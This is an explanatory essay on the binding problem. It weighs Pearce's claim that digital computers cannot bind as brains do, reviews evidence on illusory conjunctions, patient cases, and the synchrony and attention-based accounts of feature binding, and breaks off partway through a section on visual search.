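# Can a serial digital computer solve the binding problem, and does this limit whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence?

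## The question and the terms it uses

The binding problem is how a brain that processes colour, shape and motion in different places represents whole objects, and why its owner seems to have a single experience of them all. Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into software closely enough that the copy works as the original did. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce argued that digital computers cannot bind as brains do, and that copying a brain into one therefore would not lead to superintelligence in the full sense he gives that word.

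When a person looks at a red square beside a blue circle, different groups of neurons in their visual system respond to different features: some to edges and outlines, some to colour, some to movement. This division shows up after certain brain injuries. People with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, stop seeing movement although they can still see objects. In a simplified case with only four groups, one each for red, blue, square and circle, all four would be active. They would also all be active if the square were blue and the circle red, so a list of active groups doesn't specify which colour goes with which shape, although the person plainly knows. Many real visual neurons respond to more than one feature, and only in one part of the visual field. How far that eases the difficulty is a question for experiment.

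The person sees a red square next to a blue circle, all in one view, and does not seem to have separate experiences of redness and squareness that must then be matched up. In *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), Pearce told Magnus Vinding that when someone sees a cat, neurons for its edges, motion and colour fire in synchrony, yet no brain scan shows a cat with its features joined. Writers use "binding" both for working out which features belong to the same object (feature binding) and for the joining of many contents into one experience (phenomenal binding), which causes a good deal of confusion.

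### Neurons and computers

Neurons signal mainly by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and the neuron fires when that voltage passes a threshold. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. There the spike usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Pearce puts a neuron's maximum rate at about 200 spikes a second and notes that silicon processors seem to be millions of times faster. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and billions of them receive and add up signals at the same time.

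A digital computer works quite differently. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared it to a clerk who calculates on paper and follows a book of rules exactly. The machine's store holds both numbers and instructions, like the clerk's paper and rule book. Its executive unit carries out single operations, such as multiplication, and its control ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. In Turing's sample instruction, the machine adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in position 4302. The machine holds this instruction as a string of digits, 6809430217, in which the final 17 specifies the operation. Other instructions make the control jump to a different place in the list if a certain position holds a zero. These jumps let a short program repeat its steps as often as the job requires.

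A serial machine runs one instruction at a time on one processor. A parallel machine splits a job into parts, has several processors work on them at once, and coordinates the results. To work out a company's payroll, a serial machine goes through the employees one by one, while a parallel machine can divide them among its processors. According to Livermore Computing, the supercomputing centre of a US national laboratory, virtually all stand-alone computers, including laptops, now have parallel hardware. Each processor still follows the old design of memory, control unit and arithmetic unit. The strictly serial computer is now mostly an idealisation, but it is a useful one because if a machine that does one thing at a time can bind, then binding does not require parallel hardware.

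The simplest serial machine is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as having a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each with room for one symbol. At every step it scans one square, and the symbol there and the machine's present state determine what it prints, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A machine with two states can print 0, 1, 0, 1 without end by printing a 0, moving right and entering its second state, then printing a 1, moving right and returning to its first. The tape and the number of steps are unlimited, so "computable" in this theory means computable given any amount of memory and time. Some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

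These simple devices matter here because one can stand in for another. Many machines jump from one definite state to the next, and a table can list which state follows which. Turing pointed out that a digital computer programmed with that table can work out what the other machine would do, and so mimic it. He called digital computers universal machines because they can do this for any such "discrete-state" machine, with a new program each time. The computer needs enough storage, and enough speed if the imitation has to keep up with the original. Turing also admitted that, strictly speaking, no discrete-state machines exist, since everything moves continuously. For most purposes we can ignore the positions a light switch passes through between on and off, but someone has to show that we can ignore a brain's in-between states too.

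### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal workings may be nothing like the original's. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

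They illustrate this with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would access the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, because many different brains could have produced the same text.

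To build an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of neurons in living brains. Then they would preserve a brain, slice it very thin and image the slices to trace which neurons connect to which. This process destroys the brain. Finally, they would build a model that replaces the cells with equations. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold; more detailed ones model the ion channels in its membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. When they wrote in September 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

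The phrase "at a chosen level" in the definition means that somebody has to decide which details the model keeps, and the model omits everything below that level. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the right choice as an open, empirical question. The details they think might prove necessary range from glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) to the diffusion of signalling molecules. They also leave consciousness aside, which is reasonable in a technical survey, but it means that a model could reproduce every spike and meet their definition without anyone having shown that it experiences anything. And if binding in the brain turned out to depend on some physical process finer than spikes, a model that stopped at spikes would leave that process out.

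### Why copy a brain to get superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Mandelbaum (2022) remarks in *Everything and More* that it is unclear how large the difference must be.

Emulation appealed to its proponents because it seemed to need little theory. Nobody knows how neural structure gives rise to intelligence, and a full account may be very far off. Sandberg's assumption, which Mandelbaum quotes, was that an emulator needs to understand only the brain's component parts and how they interact. Similarly, a scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read. Sandberg and Bostrom added in 2008 that progress toward emulation would be measurable, whereas nobody could then tell how far artificial intelligence was from success. In 2014 Sandberg estimated a 50% chance that emulation would arrive by 2064.

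A copy of this kind would at first be no cleverer than the person it came from, but it could be improved because it is software. On faster hardware the same mind would think faster, and a human-level mind that runs much faster than a brain counts as what Bostrom calls weak superintelligence. Its owners could also store and duplicate it cheaply, making a thousand copies of one good engineer. Editing might improve it further. Pearce himself counts it as an advantage of software that people can quickly change, test and debug it, which nobody can do with a living brain. Experimenters could alter one copy of a mind, compare it with an unaltered copy and keep whatever changes helped.

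Mandelbaum is sceptical about all this, for a reason that bears on binding. He argues that a belief is plausibly whatever plays a belief's role, which is to be caused by perception, serve as a premise in inferences, and combine with desires to produce action. If so, a copy with the same organisation would have the same beliefs. It is much less obvious, he thinks, that the experience of seeing green is a matter of role alone. But he allows that an emulation that failed to preserve the person might serve as a step towards superintelligence.

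### Where the question comes from

Pearce's essay appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer collection on the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. Much of the essay concerns the genetic enhancement of humans. In a discussion of perception, Pearce writes that brains, "unlike classical digital computers", can simultaneously bind edges, colours and motion into unified objects, which belong to one unified world and appear to one momentarily unified self. "Classical" here means non-quantum. Some pages later, Pearce says there is no evidence that anyone could ever program "serial digital computers" to understand the varieties of consciousness.

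Pearce's claim covers parallel computers as well as serial ones. He sees no way for classical parallelism alone to produce a unified subject, and he told Vinding the same about artificial neural networks, however well connected and well trained. In 2025, on his website HedWeb, he extended the claim to large language models. He thinks brains have a kind of unity that all these machines lack, and that it rests on quantum coherence, in which the parts of a physical system share a single quantum state. He describes this as a conjecture and says it is not a mainstream view.

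In the same essay, Pearce wrote that people who expect to build superintelligence presuppose that their ignorance of how binding works does not matter. Some of them think consciousness is irrelevant to cognition. Others think emulation will let them "finesse our ignorance", because a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce binding whether or not anyone understood it. Pearce argued that there are no grounds for either belief. He did not deny that a universal machine with infinite time and memory could formally simulate the behaviour of any process that can be digitised. He questioned what a real computer could do and discover, and whether there would be a conscious subject to make the discoveries.

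Asking whether a serial computer can solve the binding problem, and whether this limits emulation, therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the machine can do the task. Shown the red square and the blue circle, it should be able to say which shape is red, pick that one up on request, and notice when the colours are swapped. Its behaviour settles this question, although the time it takes may matter a great deal in practice. The second is whether the machine would have one experience. It could pass every such test without showing whether the square and the circle both appear to a single subject, or to any subject at all. The answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

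Does either answer limit intelligence? A machine that mixed up the colours and shapes of objects would clearly be less capable. A machine that matched them correctly but had no unified experience would fall short only if such experience serves a function that nothing else can, or if the definition of superintelligence requires it. Pearce's stricter notion, full-spectrum superintelligence, does require it, and the capacity to generate phenomenally unified objects is the first requirement he lists.

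## Four problems that share the name "binding"

A person who looks at the red square and the blue circle and says "the square is red" has at least divided the scene into two objects and matched each colour to its shape. If they add that the square is left of the circle, they must also track which shape is on which side, since the same words in another order describe a different scene. Researchers use "binding" for all three tasks and for unified experience. Revonsuo complained in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* that it was by no means clear what the binding problem was supposed to be, and noted that some versions of it never mention consciousness.

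A review by Feldman, summarised in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, divided the subject into coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding. For asking what a computer can do, it is more useful to distinguish segregation, feature binding, variable binding and phenomenal binding.

### Dividing a scene into objects

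Segregation means working out which parts of a scene belong together as one thing. When a cow stands behind a tree, its front and rear reach the eye as separate patches with a trunk between them. The psychologist Anne Treisman used this example in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* to explain why vision groups patches that share a colour or move together, which is that they are usually parts of one object. A viewer who counts one cow rather than two has solved the problem. Pointing, reaching and tracing an outline test it equally well, so behaviour can show success.

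The right way to divide a scene into objects depends partly on the purpose. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, note that people easily pick out a tree, a hole or a river, yet it is hard to say formally what makes each of these an object. A robot has to separate the apples from the tree if it is picking fruit, but not if it only has to drive round the tree.

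Segregation seems to rely mostly on single features. Treisman reported that people immediately see the boundary between a patch of red shapes and a patch of green ones, or between curved and straight lines. They find it much harder to see the boundary when one side has green circles and red triangles and the other has red circles and green triangles. Both sides then have the same colours and shapes, paired differently.

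### Matching features to objects

The four groups of neurons for red, blue, square and circle show why feature binding is difficult. Each group acts as a detector, written as 1 when active and 0 when silent, in that order. A red square gives 1010 and a blue circle gives 0101, so the two together give 1111. A blue square (0110) and a red circle (1001) together also give 1111. Any later stage that receives only these four signals gets the same input from both scenes, so it cannot respond to them differently. Greff and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear. They trace the point to Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, who made it in 1961, and they use its later name, the "superposition catastrophe".

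One remedy is a detector for each combination. A red-square detector and a blue-circle detector would respond to the first scene, and a different pair would respond to the second. This works well for two colours and two shapes, but the number of detectors rises steeply. Suppose objects vary in colour, shape, size, orientation and direction of movement, with ten values of each. Detecting each value separately takes 50 detectors (10 × 5), whereas detecting every full combination takes 100,000 (10⁵). A sixth property with ten values would add ten detectors to the first scheme and bring the second to a million, most of which would never be used in a lifetime.

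Some compromises need fewer detectors. Five dimensions make ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, so 1,000 detectors would cover every pair of features. They settle which features go together when two objects are in view, but can leave some doubt with three or more. Another option is to repeat the 50 simple detectors at each place in the visual field, which would take 5,000 detectors for a hundred places. If "red" and "square" are then both active on the left, the square is red. This scheme fails when objects overlap or when one place is large enough to hold two of them. Later sections cover which of these schemes brains and AI models use.

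Behaviour can show success here too, such as picking up the red shape on request, but the test has to include arbitrary combinations, because a system that has learned that bananas are yellow will give the right colour for a banana without matching the colour to the object.

### Keeping track of roles

Variable binding is the task of keeping track of which item fills which role. "Ann gave Ben the book" and "Ben gave Ann the book" contain the same words, so you can't tell from a list of the words who now has the book. The task resembles feature binding, but a colour and a shape usually share a location, while a giver and the act of giving need not. The range of things to be bound is also far wider, because almost anything can fill a role, including a person whose name the listener has only just heard. With 1,000 nouns and three roles, a detector for each noun in each role requires 3,000 detectors,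 while a detector for each complete arrangement requires a billion.

A conventional computer program does this routinely. It reserves one memory location for the giver and another for the recipient, and looks up whichever it needs. A system succeeds if it can correctly identify who has the book, and draw the right conclusions from that, when the names are new and the order changes.

Greff and colleagues think one general mechanism for combining information as needed could serve perception, language and reasoning, though they say it is less clear how to build it. If they are right, feature binding and variable binding may be the same engineering problem. The two tasks would still need separate tests, since a system might pass one and fail the other.

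### Having one experience

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, distinguish phenomenal binding from functional binding. Functional binding succeeds when a system acts appropriately because it has connected the right pieces of information, which it can do by handling them one after another. They argue that phenomenal binding requires the pieces to be present together in a single experience.

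They also separate it from the better-known "hard problem" of consciousness, which asks why any processing comes with experience at all. The phenomenal binding problem asks why we have one complex experience instead of many simple ones. If every neuron in the visual system had its own tiny experience, such as a speck of red or a short edge, the brain would contain plenty of experience, but nobody would see the whole square.

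Success here would mean that the square and the circle both appear to one subject, which behaviour alone cannot establish. We trust what other people say about their experience because their brains are like ours and each of us can draw on our own experience. A machine that prints "I see both shapes at once" may do so only because it has matched the features correctly or learned what people say in such situations. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson allow that unified experience may be identical with a particular type of information processing. If so, someone who knew the type could inspect a machine to find out whether it has unified experience, but they would be relying on a theory of consciousness as well as on the machine's behaviour.

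### When healthy people mispair features

Treisman and Schmidt (1982) showed that people do mix features up, so the four-detector example is more than a theoretical puzzle. Participants saw a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end for about 200 milliseconds. They had to report the digits first, which made them spread their attention across the row, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. Treisman says that on about a third of trials they combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another, nearly as often as they reported a correct pairing. She called these errors illusory conjunctions.

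Some of those errors could be guesses, since a person who misses a letter's colour will sometimes guess one that was elsewhere in the row. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes in detail another of the 1982 experiments, which addressed this problem. People looked for a particular coloured letter, such as a red N. Some displays without the target contained a green N, a red X and a blue S, so the target's colour and letter were both present but in different items. Others had a brown X instead of the red one, so they contained no red. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of the first kind and 22% of the second, and found it on 68% of the trials when it was there. Much of the error was therefore misperception of a colour, and the difference of 13 percentage points is the better estimate of how often people mispaired what they had seen.

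In his own experiments, Prinzmetal showed people two rows of circles for an average of 80 milliseconds and asked whether any circle contained a plus sign. When there was no plus, but one circle contained a vertical line and another a horizontal one, people reported a plus on 22% of trials if the lines were in the same row and on 15% if they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. When the two lines had the same orientation and so could not make a plus, the figures were 7% and 5%. How people grouped the display therefore affected which features they joined. Five of the twelve participants also remarked, without being asked, that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two lines. He had told them that no display contained this many, which suggests that they saw some of the illusory pluses and were not just answering wrongly.

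Researchers still dispute what causes these errors. In *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, Henderson and McClelland (2020) reported that several of their first attempts to produce illusory conjunctions failed. They think many published cases come from crowding, in which items placed close together interfere with one another, but crowding cannot explain swaps between letters on opposite sides of the display. Memory may also contribute, because people who report the digits first may forget which colour went with which letter. When Henderson and McClelland had people report the letter first, the effect disappeared in one experiment. In another, a cue after each display indicated which to report first, and the effect shrank but remained. Some of the mispairing therefore seems to happen in perception, although producing it takes rather special conditions.

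### What patients report

One man, R.M., made such errors without any flashing or hurrying. He had two strokes, the first in 1991 when he was 54, which damaged the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the top and back of the brain, on both sides. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described him in *Science* in 1995. When they showed him a red X and a yellow O, he would say that he saw a yellow X. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* quotes him as saying "it keeps shifting colors" and "the color is floating off to one side". He could read letters and name colours, but he could no longer reliably put the two together. *A world unglued* reports that he was also very poor at saying where things were on a screen, which fits the idea that a shared location helps to tie features to each other.

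Damage to the parietal lobes on both sides can also cause simultanagnosia, an inability to see more than one object at a time. It is a symptom of Balint syndrome, along with difficulty locating things and a fixed gaze. Coslett and Lie (2007), in *Simultanagnosia*, tested a patient, K.E., with pairs of words, pictures or letters. Even with unlimited viewing time, he typically reported both items on fewer than half of the trials.

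*Seeing without a Scene* describes a woman whose doctor held up a comb and a pipe, one behind the other. She said she saw the comb or the pipe, but never both. At one point she mentioned the doctor's white coat, paused for several seconds, and said she thought there was "like a comb and a jacket that kind of thing". When the doctor showed her an opaque yellow water pitcher, she said it looked like a pitcher of lemonade, attributing the pitcher's colour to a drink that wasn't there.

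Akinetopsia, or motion blindness, is a different kind of loss. The best-known patient, L.M., had strokes on both sides of the brain that affected area MT, where many neurons respond to movement. According to early reports, she saw colour and fine detail normally and had lost only the perception of motion. The review *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* cites cases like hers as convincing evidence that the brain handles different features by partly independent systems. L.M. mostly could not see movement at all, whereas R.M. saw colours but paired them with the wrong objects. Her case is therefore evidence about whether the brain separates features, which is what would make binding necessary, rather than about what happens when binding goes wrong, as R.M.'s is.

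Even the separation was less clean than the early reports suggested. Scholte and de Haan (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Beyond binding* and pointed out that L.M. could detect slow movement and recognise the movements of living bodies. She also had trouble with some shapes and with copying complex figures.

### Can the task and the experience come apart?

A system might pair features correctly without having a unified experience. A few lines of code can store the records "left: square, red" and "right: circle, blue", answer any question about them and detect a swap. Few people would credit that program with an experience of the scene. It would have one if all successful processing of this kind came with experience, but Percy and Gómez-Emilsson give two reasons to doubt such a general rule. A brain processes information at many levels at once, in its molecules, neurons and larger regions,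 while a person's experience at a given moment seems to be at only one level. Brains also process a great deal of information unconsciously.

Some evidence also comes from patients with visual extinction, who can see a single object on either side but miss one when two appear together. *Unconscious Familiarity-based Color-Form Binding* (Rappaport, Riddoch and colleagues, 2016) treats results from such patients as evidence that the brain can join a familiar colour to a familiar shape unconsciously. This evidence is weaker than the example of the program, because the patients are conscious people who miss one item, and the brain may not need to match a familiar pair anew. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* (Treccani, 2018) argues that feature binding is critically involved in conscious vision. Both claims can be true if binding is necessary but not sufficient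 for ordinary visual experience.

The opposite case, a unified experience with the pairings wrong, is easier to find. A healthy person who sees a green T where there was a red one still sees a single object with one colour among the other letters, so the experience is unified even though the pairing is wrong. R.M.'s case is harder to interpret. Advocates of integrated information theory hold that an experience of fragments is still one experience, because nobody could notice that two things don't belong together without experiencing both together. On that view, when R.M. sees a letter in one place and its colour in another, both are part of a single experience. But he might instead have had several brief experiences in succession and combined them when he described them. The woman who paused before she mentioned the comb and the jacket might have done the same.

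The healthy case alone shows that mispairing features does not prove that experience is disunified. If a machine confuses the colours of two shapes, that counts against its feature binding but is not evidence either way about its experience.

### Whether there is a binding problem at all

Scholte and de Haan doubt that the brain has a feature-binding problem to solve. The usual account assumes that the brain separates objects into colour, shape and motion and must then reassemble them. They point to recordings in which the same neurons respond to several features at once, and to a study they worked on that tested eight visual features in more than 300 stroke patients. They say it found no consistent link between losing the perception of one feature and damage to a particular brain region. They think the visual system represents combinations of features that naturally occur together, such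 as the colour, roundness and smooth skin of an apple.

This would also reduce the number of combined detectors needed. The figure of 100,000 applies only if every combination matters equally, but most combinations rarely occur in nature. Scholte and de Haan regard illusory conjunctions as a product of laboratory experiments, which briefly show people arbitrary combinations that the visual system has had no reason to learn.

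Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replied that people mispair colour and motion even when they are not hurried. In one illusion, red dots drift one way and green dots the other in the middle of a display, and the directions are reversed towards its edges. People who look near the middle can see all the red dots moving the same way, because the pairing from the centre spreads to the edges. In another, a pattern changes colour exactly halfway through each turn, so each colour appears equally with both directions, yet people report that it turns mostly clockwise while it is green. Arnold also disputes the stroke study, saying that it did link selective losses of motion perception to damage in two regions, which he connects with integrating visual information.

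Arnold has the stronger argument, at least about the task. Neurons that respond to several features make binding easier, and familiar objects may need very little of it. But a red square beside a blue circle is an arbitrary combination, and anyone who sees it clearly can say which shape is which color. Scholte and de Haan acknowledge that attention can boost the brain's response to new or complicated combinations. Their argument counts against a special stage at which the brain reassembles separate features, but a system without that stage still has to pair the features correctly.

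They also leave phenomenal binding open, since they grant that someone still has to explain how activity spread across the brain produces a coherent perceptual experience. Garson, by contrast, claimed to dissolve that problem by arguing that the brain can combine sight with sound by the same means it uses to combine features within sight. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson reply that this explains how the information comes together but not why anyone experiences it together.

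A more radical reply is that people are wrong to suppose consciousness is unified. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think the problem remains even if this is true. Anyone who has seen two words at the same moment has had some contents joined in one experience, and that still needs an explanation, even though experience may well be patchy and may become unified only when someone attends to it.

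## How brains bind features, and how much of it happens in parallel

Pearce's contrast between brains and digital computers depends partly on the idea that a brain binds edges, colours and motion simultaneously. When the red square and the blue circle come into view, neurons for every part of the scene start responding together, without a central unit processing the parts one by one. But this doesn't imply that the brain pairs red with square at the same moment as it pairs blue with circle. Some of the mechanisms neuroscientists have proposed for the pairing would handle every object in view at once, while others would handle one object at a time.

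### Neurons that respond to combinations

The simplest proposal is that brains have combined detectors, such as one for red squares. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to combinations of features, and according to *The Importance of Being Relevant*, other researchers soon proposed that such cells do the binding. In *Solving the binding problem* (2023), the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema gives the example of a neuron that responds only to red vertical lines. Whenever it fires, something in its part of the visual field is both red and vertical, so no later stage has to match the color to the orientation.

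These neurons are selective because of how they are wired. Signals from the eyes reach V1, the primary visual cortex, where each neuron responds to simple features in a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. V1 neurons send signals to other areas, where neurons respond to larger and more complicated patterns, and eventually to categories such as zebras. Roelfsema says this forward wave lasts about 100 milliseconds each time the eyes come to rest. The neurons in an area all work at the same time, so whatever binding the wiring provides happens in parallel.

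But the wiring can't cover every combination of features, because there are more possible combinations than neurons. It is most likely to fall short for arbitrary pairings, such as the colours and movements in Arnold's illusions. And because a zebra neuron fires for many different pictures of zebras, it signals that a zebra is present but not which of the edges in view are the zebra's. Someone reaching for a toy zebra in a full box needs to know which edges those are.

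Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, expected pairing features at one place to be fairly straightforward, because areas of the visual cortex form maps of the visual field. Joining parts in different places, such as the front and rear of a cow behind a tree, is harder.

### Binding by synchrony

A different proposal avoids the shortage of neurons by using the timing of their spikes. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* credits Legendy, Milner and von der Malsburg with arriving at it independently. In the version von der Malsburg published in 1981, each neuron carries two signals. Its firing rate indicates how well the scene matches the feature it responds to, and the timing of its spikes indicates which object the feature belongs to.

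When someone sees a red square and a blue circle, the red and square neurons might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the blue and circle neurons at 12, 37 and 62. The same four groups would be active for a blue square and a red circle, but the blue neurons would then fire in step with the square neurons. A later neuron that fires only when spikes from the red and square groups arrive within a few milliseconds of each other would respond to the first scene but not the second.

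This would be parallel binding in a strong sense, since several objects could each have their own rhythm at the same time. Shadlen and Movshon noted, however, that a rhythm of 40 cycles a second leaves only 25 milliseconds per cycle. If spikes count as simultaneous when they fall within 5 to 10 milliseconds of each other, only two to five objects fit in each cycle.

The main evidence that neurons bind features by firing in synchrony came from cats. *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* (Gray and Singer, 1989) found that neurons fired rhythmically, at around 40 cycles a second, in response to well-aligned bars of light. In the same year, Gray, König, Engel and Singer reported recordings from pairs of sites about 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Activity at the two sites was most strongly correlated when one long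 bar covered both receptive fields, less so with two separate bars, and least when the bars moved in opposite directions. A person would see the first display as one object and the last as two, so synchrony seemed to follow perceived grouping. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* describes how Wolf Singer and his co-workers developed this into the "binding by synchrony" hypothesis, in which shared oscillations align the spikes of distant neurons to within milliseconds.

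### The case against synchrony

Shadlen and Movshon judged the theory "untenable". They argued that even if neurons did mark objects this way, synchrony would only signal the result of binding. Some other process would first have to determine that the neurons for red and square belong together, and the theory did not describe that process.

They also doubted that a cortical neuron could detect such a code. They imagined a neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random about ten times a second. After any given spike, three more would arrive within 5 milliseconds only about 1.4% of the time, or roughly once a second, so a cluster of four spikes would stand out. But a real cortical neuron has between 3,000 and 10,000 synapses, and about a thousand of its near neighbours excite it directly. If those thousand also fired ten times a second, about 50 spikes would reach it every 5 milliseconds by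 chance, and it is hard to see how a few synchronised spikes could have a special effect. A neuron that did respond only when the red and square groups fired together would also be another red-square detector, which von der Malsburg had hoped to do without.

The result from cats may have a more ordinary explanation. Nearby neurons tend to have correlated activity because they share connections. A long bar also activates the neurons between the two recording sites, and those neurons could have linked the sites whether or not the cat's brain was treating the bar as one object. Shadlen and Movshon also noted that the 1989 report gave this comparison for only two cases. Laboratories disagreed about how common the oscillations were. Singer's group and some others found them in about half of their recordings, but most laboratories found them at 2% to 5% of sites.

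Anaesthetised cats cannot report how they group what is in front of them, so Shadlen and Movshon proposed a better test. A monkey would look at a tangle of overlapping arrows and move its eyes to the far end of the cued arrow while experimenters recorded from two neurons. The neurons' receptive fields would lie either on the same arrow or on different ones. If the theory was right, the neurons should synchronise more when their receptive fields lay on the same arrow.

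In 2004 Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse published a similar experiment, which Roelfsema describes in his review. Monkeys saw two curves and had to mentally trace the one that started at the point they were looking at, ignoring the other, then move their eyes to the circle at its far end. Neurons in V1 tended to fire together, but only loosely, within a window of about 100 milliseconds. The correlation was around 0.01 and was similar whether the two receptive fields lay on the same curve or on different curves. One monkey's neurons did not synchronise at all. Roelfsema had published with Singer in the 1990s on synchrony as a binding mechanism, so he was not predisposed to reject the idea.

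Other recordings gave similar results. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) tested the motion area MT with a wider range of neuron pairs and with partly hidden objects, and found that the synchrony of spikes depended little on whether the features belonged together. Roelfsema adds that fast synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, whereas the head and legs of a giraffe in a picture can activate human V1 neurons that are centimetres apart. Slower rhythms reach further, but some people have no clear alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles a second) in their brain recordings. Roelfsema thinks these people are unlikely to have trouble binding, although the studies he cites did not check.

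Experiments on mice suggest that precise timing may make little difference to downstream neurons. Histed and Maunsell made V1 neurons fire by shining light on them, either in a strong pulse of a few milliseconds or in a weak one spread over 100 milliseconds. Both pulses produced about the same number of spikes, and the mice detected the scattered spikes as well as the synchronised burst. This is only indirect evidence about binding, since detecting activity does not require matching one feature with another, and shining light on neurons drives them differently from natural vision.

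If synchrony binds features, then making parts of a picture flicker in or out of step might change how people group them. Several experiments found that people can group regions by their timing alone. Farid and Adelson (2001) used a new moving display to argue that well-established mechanisms of early vision can explain such findings without any special sensitivity to synchrony. In an experiment that Shadlen and Movshon cite, Kiper and colleagues changed the relative timing of lines that differed in orientation and found no effect on how well people divided the display into regions.

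Direct tests, with animals that had to group what they saw, have produced evidence against the synchrony hypothesis, and it is now a weak basis for claiming that brains bind many objects at once. Most of the negative results come from a few visual areas, so synchrony could still play a role elsewhere. Singer still defends the hypothesis in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, arguing that synchronised spikes have more effect on the neurons that receive them, and that a timing code lets the brain detect related neurons faster than a change in firing rate would. Roelfsema said in a press release from his institute, carried by Medical Xpress as *How does our brain create a coherent image* (2023), that many scientists still believe the theory.

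### Raising the firing rate for one object

Roelfsema thinks the brain marks an object by making the neurons that respond to its features fire faster. After the forward wave, neurons send signals back to earlier areas and sideways within their own area. If the person attends to the red square, activity increases at its location and spreads through these connections to other neurons that respond to the same object. For a moment, the neurons that respond to red and to squares fire faster than usual, while those that respond to blue and to circles do not. The areas that control speech or the hand can then use the stronger signals. To bind the circle's features, the person has to shift attention to it and repeat the process.

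The curve-tracing experiments support this account. At first, V1 neurons respond equally to the curve the monkey must follow and the one it must ignore. Later, the response to the curve it must follow increases, initially near the point where the monkey is looking and then further along. People also take longer to trace longer curves, and they are slower when another curve runs close by. Roelfsema attributes this slowing to activity having to spread through areas with small receptive fields, where it moves in shorter steps.

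Jeurissen and colleagues found a similar effect with drawings of objects. They marked two points on a line drawing and asked people whether both were on the same object. People took longer to answer when the points were further apart, and when the route between them passed through narrow parts. The researchers modelled this by counting how many circles, each as wide as the object allowed, would fit in a chain from one point to the other. The count correlated with reaction times at 0.76. The model predicted reaction times less well for recognisable objects, perhaps because neurons that recognise a whole animal can send feedback to its head and tail at once.

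Kirchberger and colleagues tested in mice whether the later activity is necessary. The mice had to detect either a striped patch on a plain grey background or a figure that differed from its background only in texture. When the researchers silenced V1 completely, the mice did badly at both tasks. When the researchers let the forward wave through and silenced V1 just afterwards, the mice could still detect the patch on grey but could no longer separate the textured figure from its background.

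This is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects can require more than the forward wave. It is weaker evidence for Roelfsema's code, because silencing V1 removes all its later activity, not just the increase for one object. Attention also raises firing rates in most of the cortex, so attended objects would produce stronger activity even if something else did the binding. These experiments also mostly concern which places belong to one object; a monkey following a curve, for example, does not have to match colours with shapes.

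Roelfsema acknowledges that nobody yet knows which connections bring the extra activity to the right neurons in other areas. Shadlen and Movshon objected that synchrony is only a label, with no explanation of how the brain decides where to put it. Their objection applies here too, but less severely, because recordings show that the extra activity spreads between parts that are connected, aligned or similar in colour. People use the same cues to group things.

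Firing rates also vary for reasons unrelated to grouping. A high-contrast object makes neurons fire faster than a faint one, whether or not anyone is attending to it. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some V1 neurons and barely affects others, so later areas could compare the two kinds to separate the effect of attention from that of contrast.

The code can bind the features of only one object at a time. In principle a second object could have an intermediate firing rate, but Roelfsema finds it difficult to imagine how later neurons would respond to the second-strongest group and not the strongest. In an experiment he ran with Houtkamp, people who had several curves to trace did so one at a time. He thinks the same limit explains why people struggle to do two tasks at once. They can take in two sights or sounds in parallel, but they can't link the second to an action until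 they have dealt with the first.

### Attention and visual search

Treisman had reached a similar view from behaviour alone. In her feature integration theory, the visual system registers colours, orientations and other simple features in parallel across the whole scene. Attention then selects one location and joins the features there. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to each item in turn whenever they need a combination of features to identify a target. The illusory conjunctions described earlier would occur when people have too little time or attention to do this.

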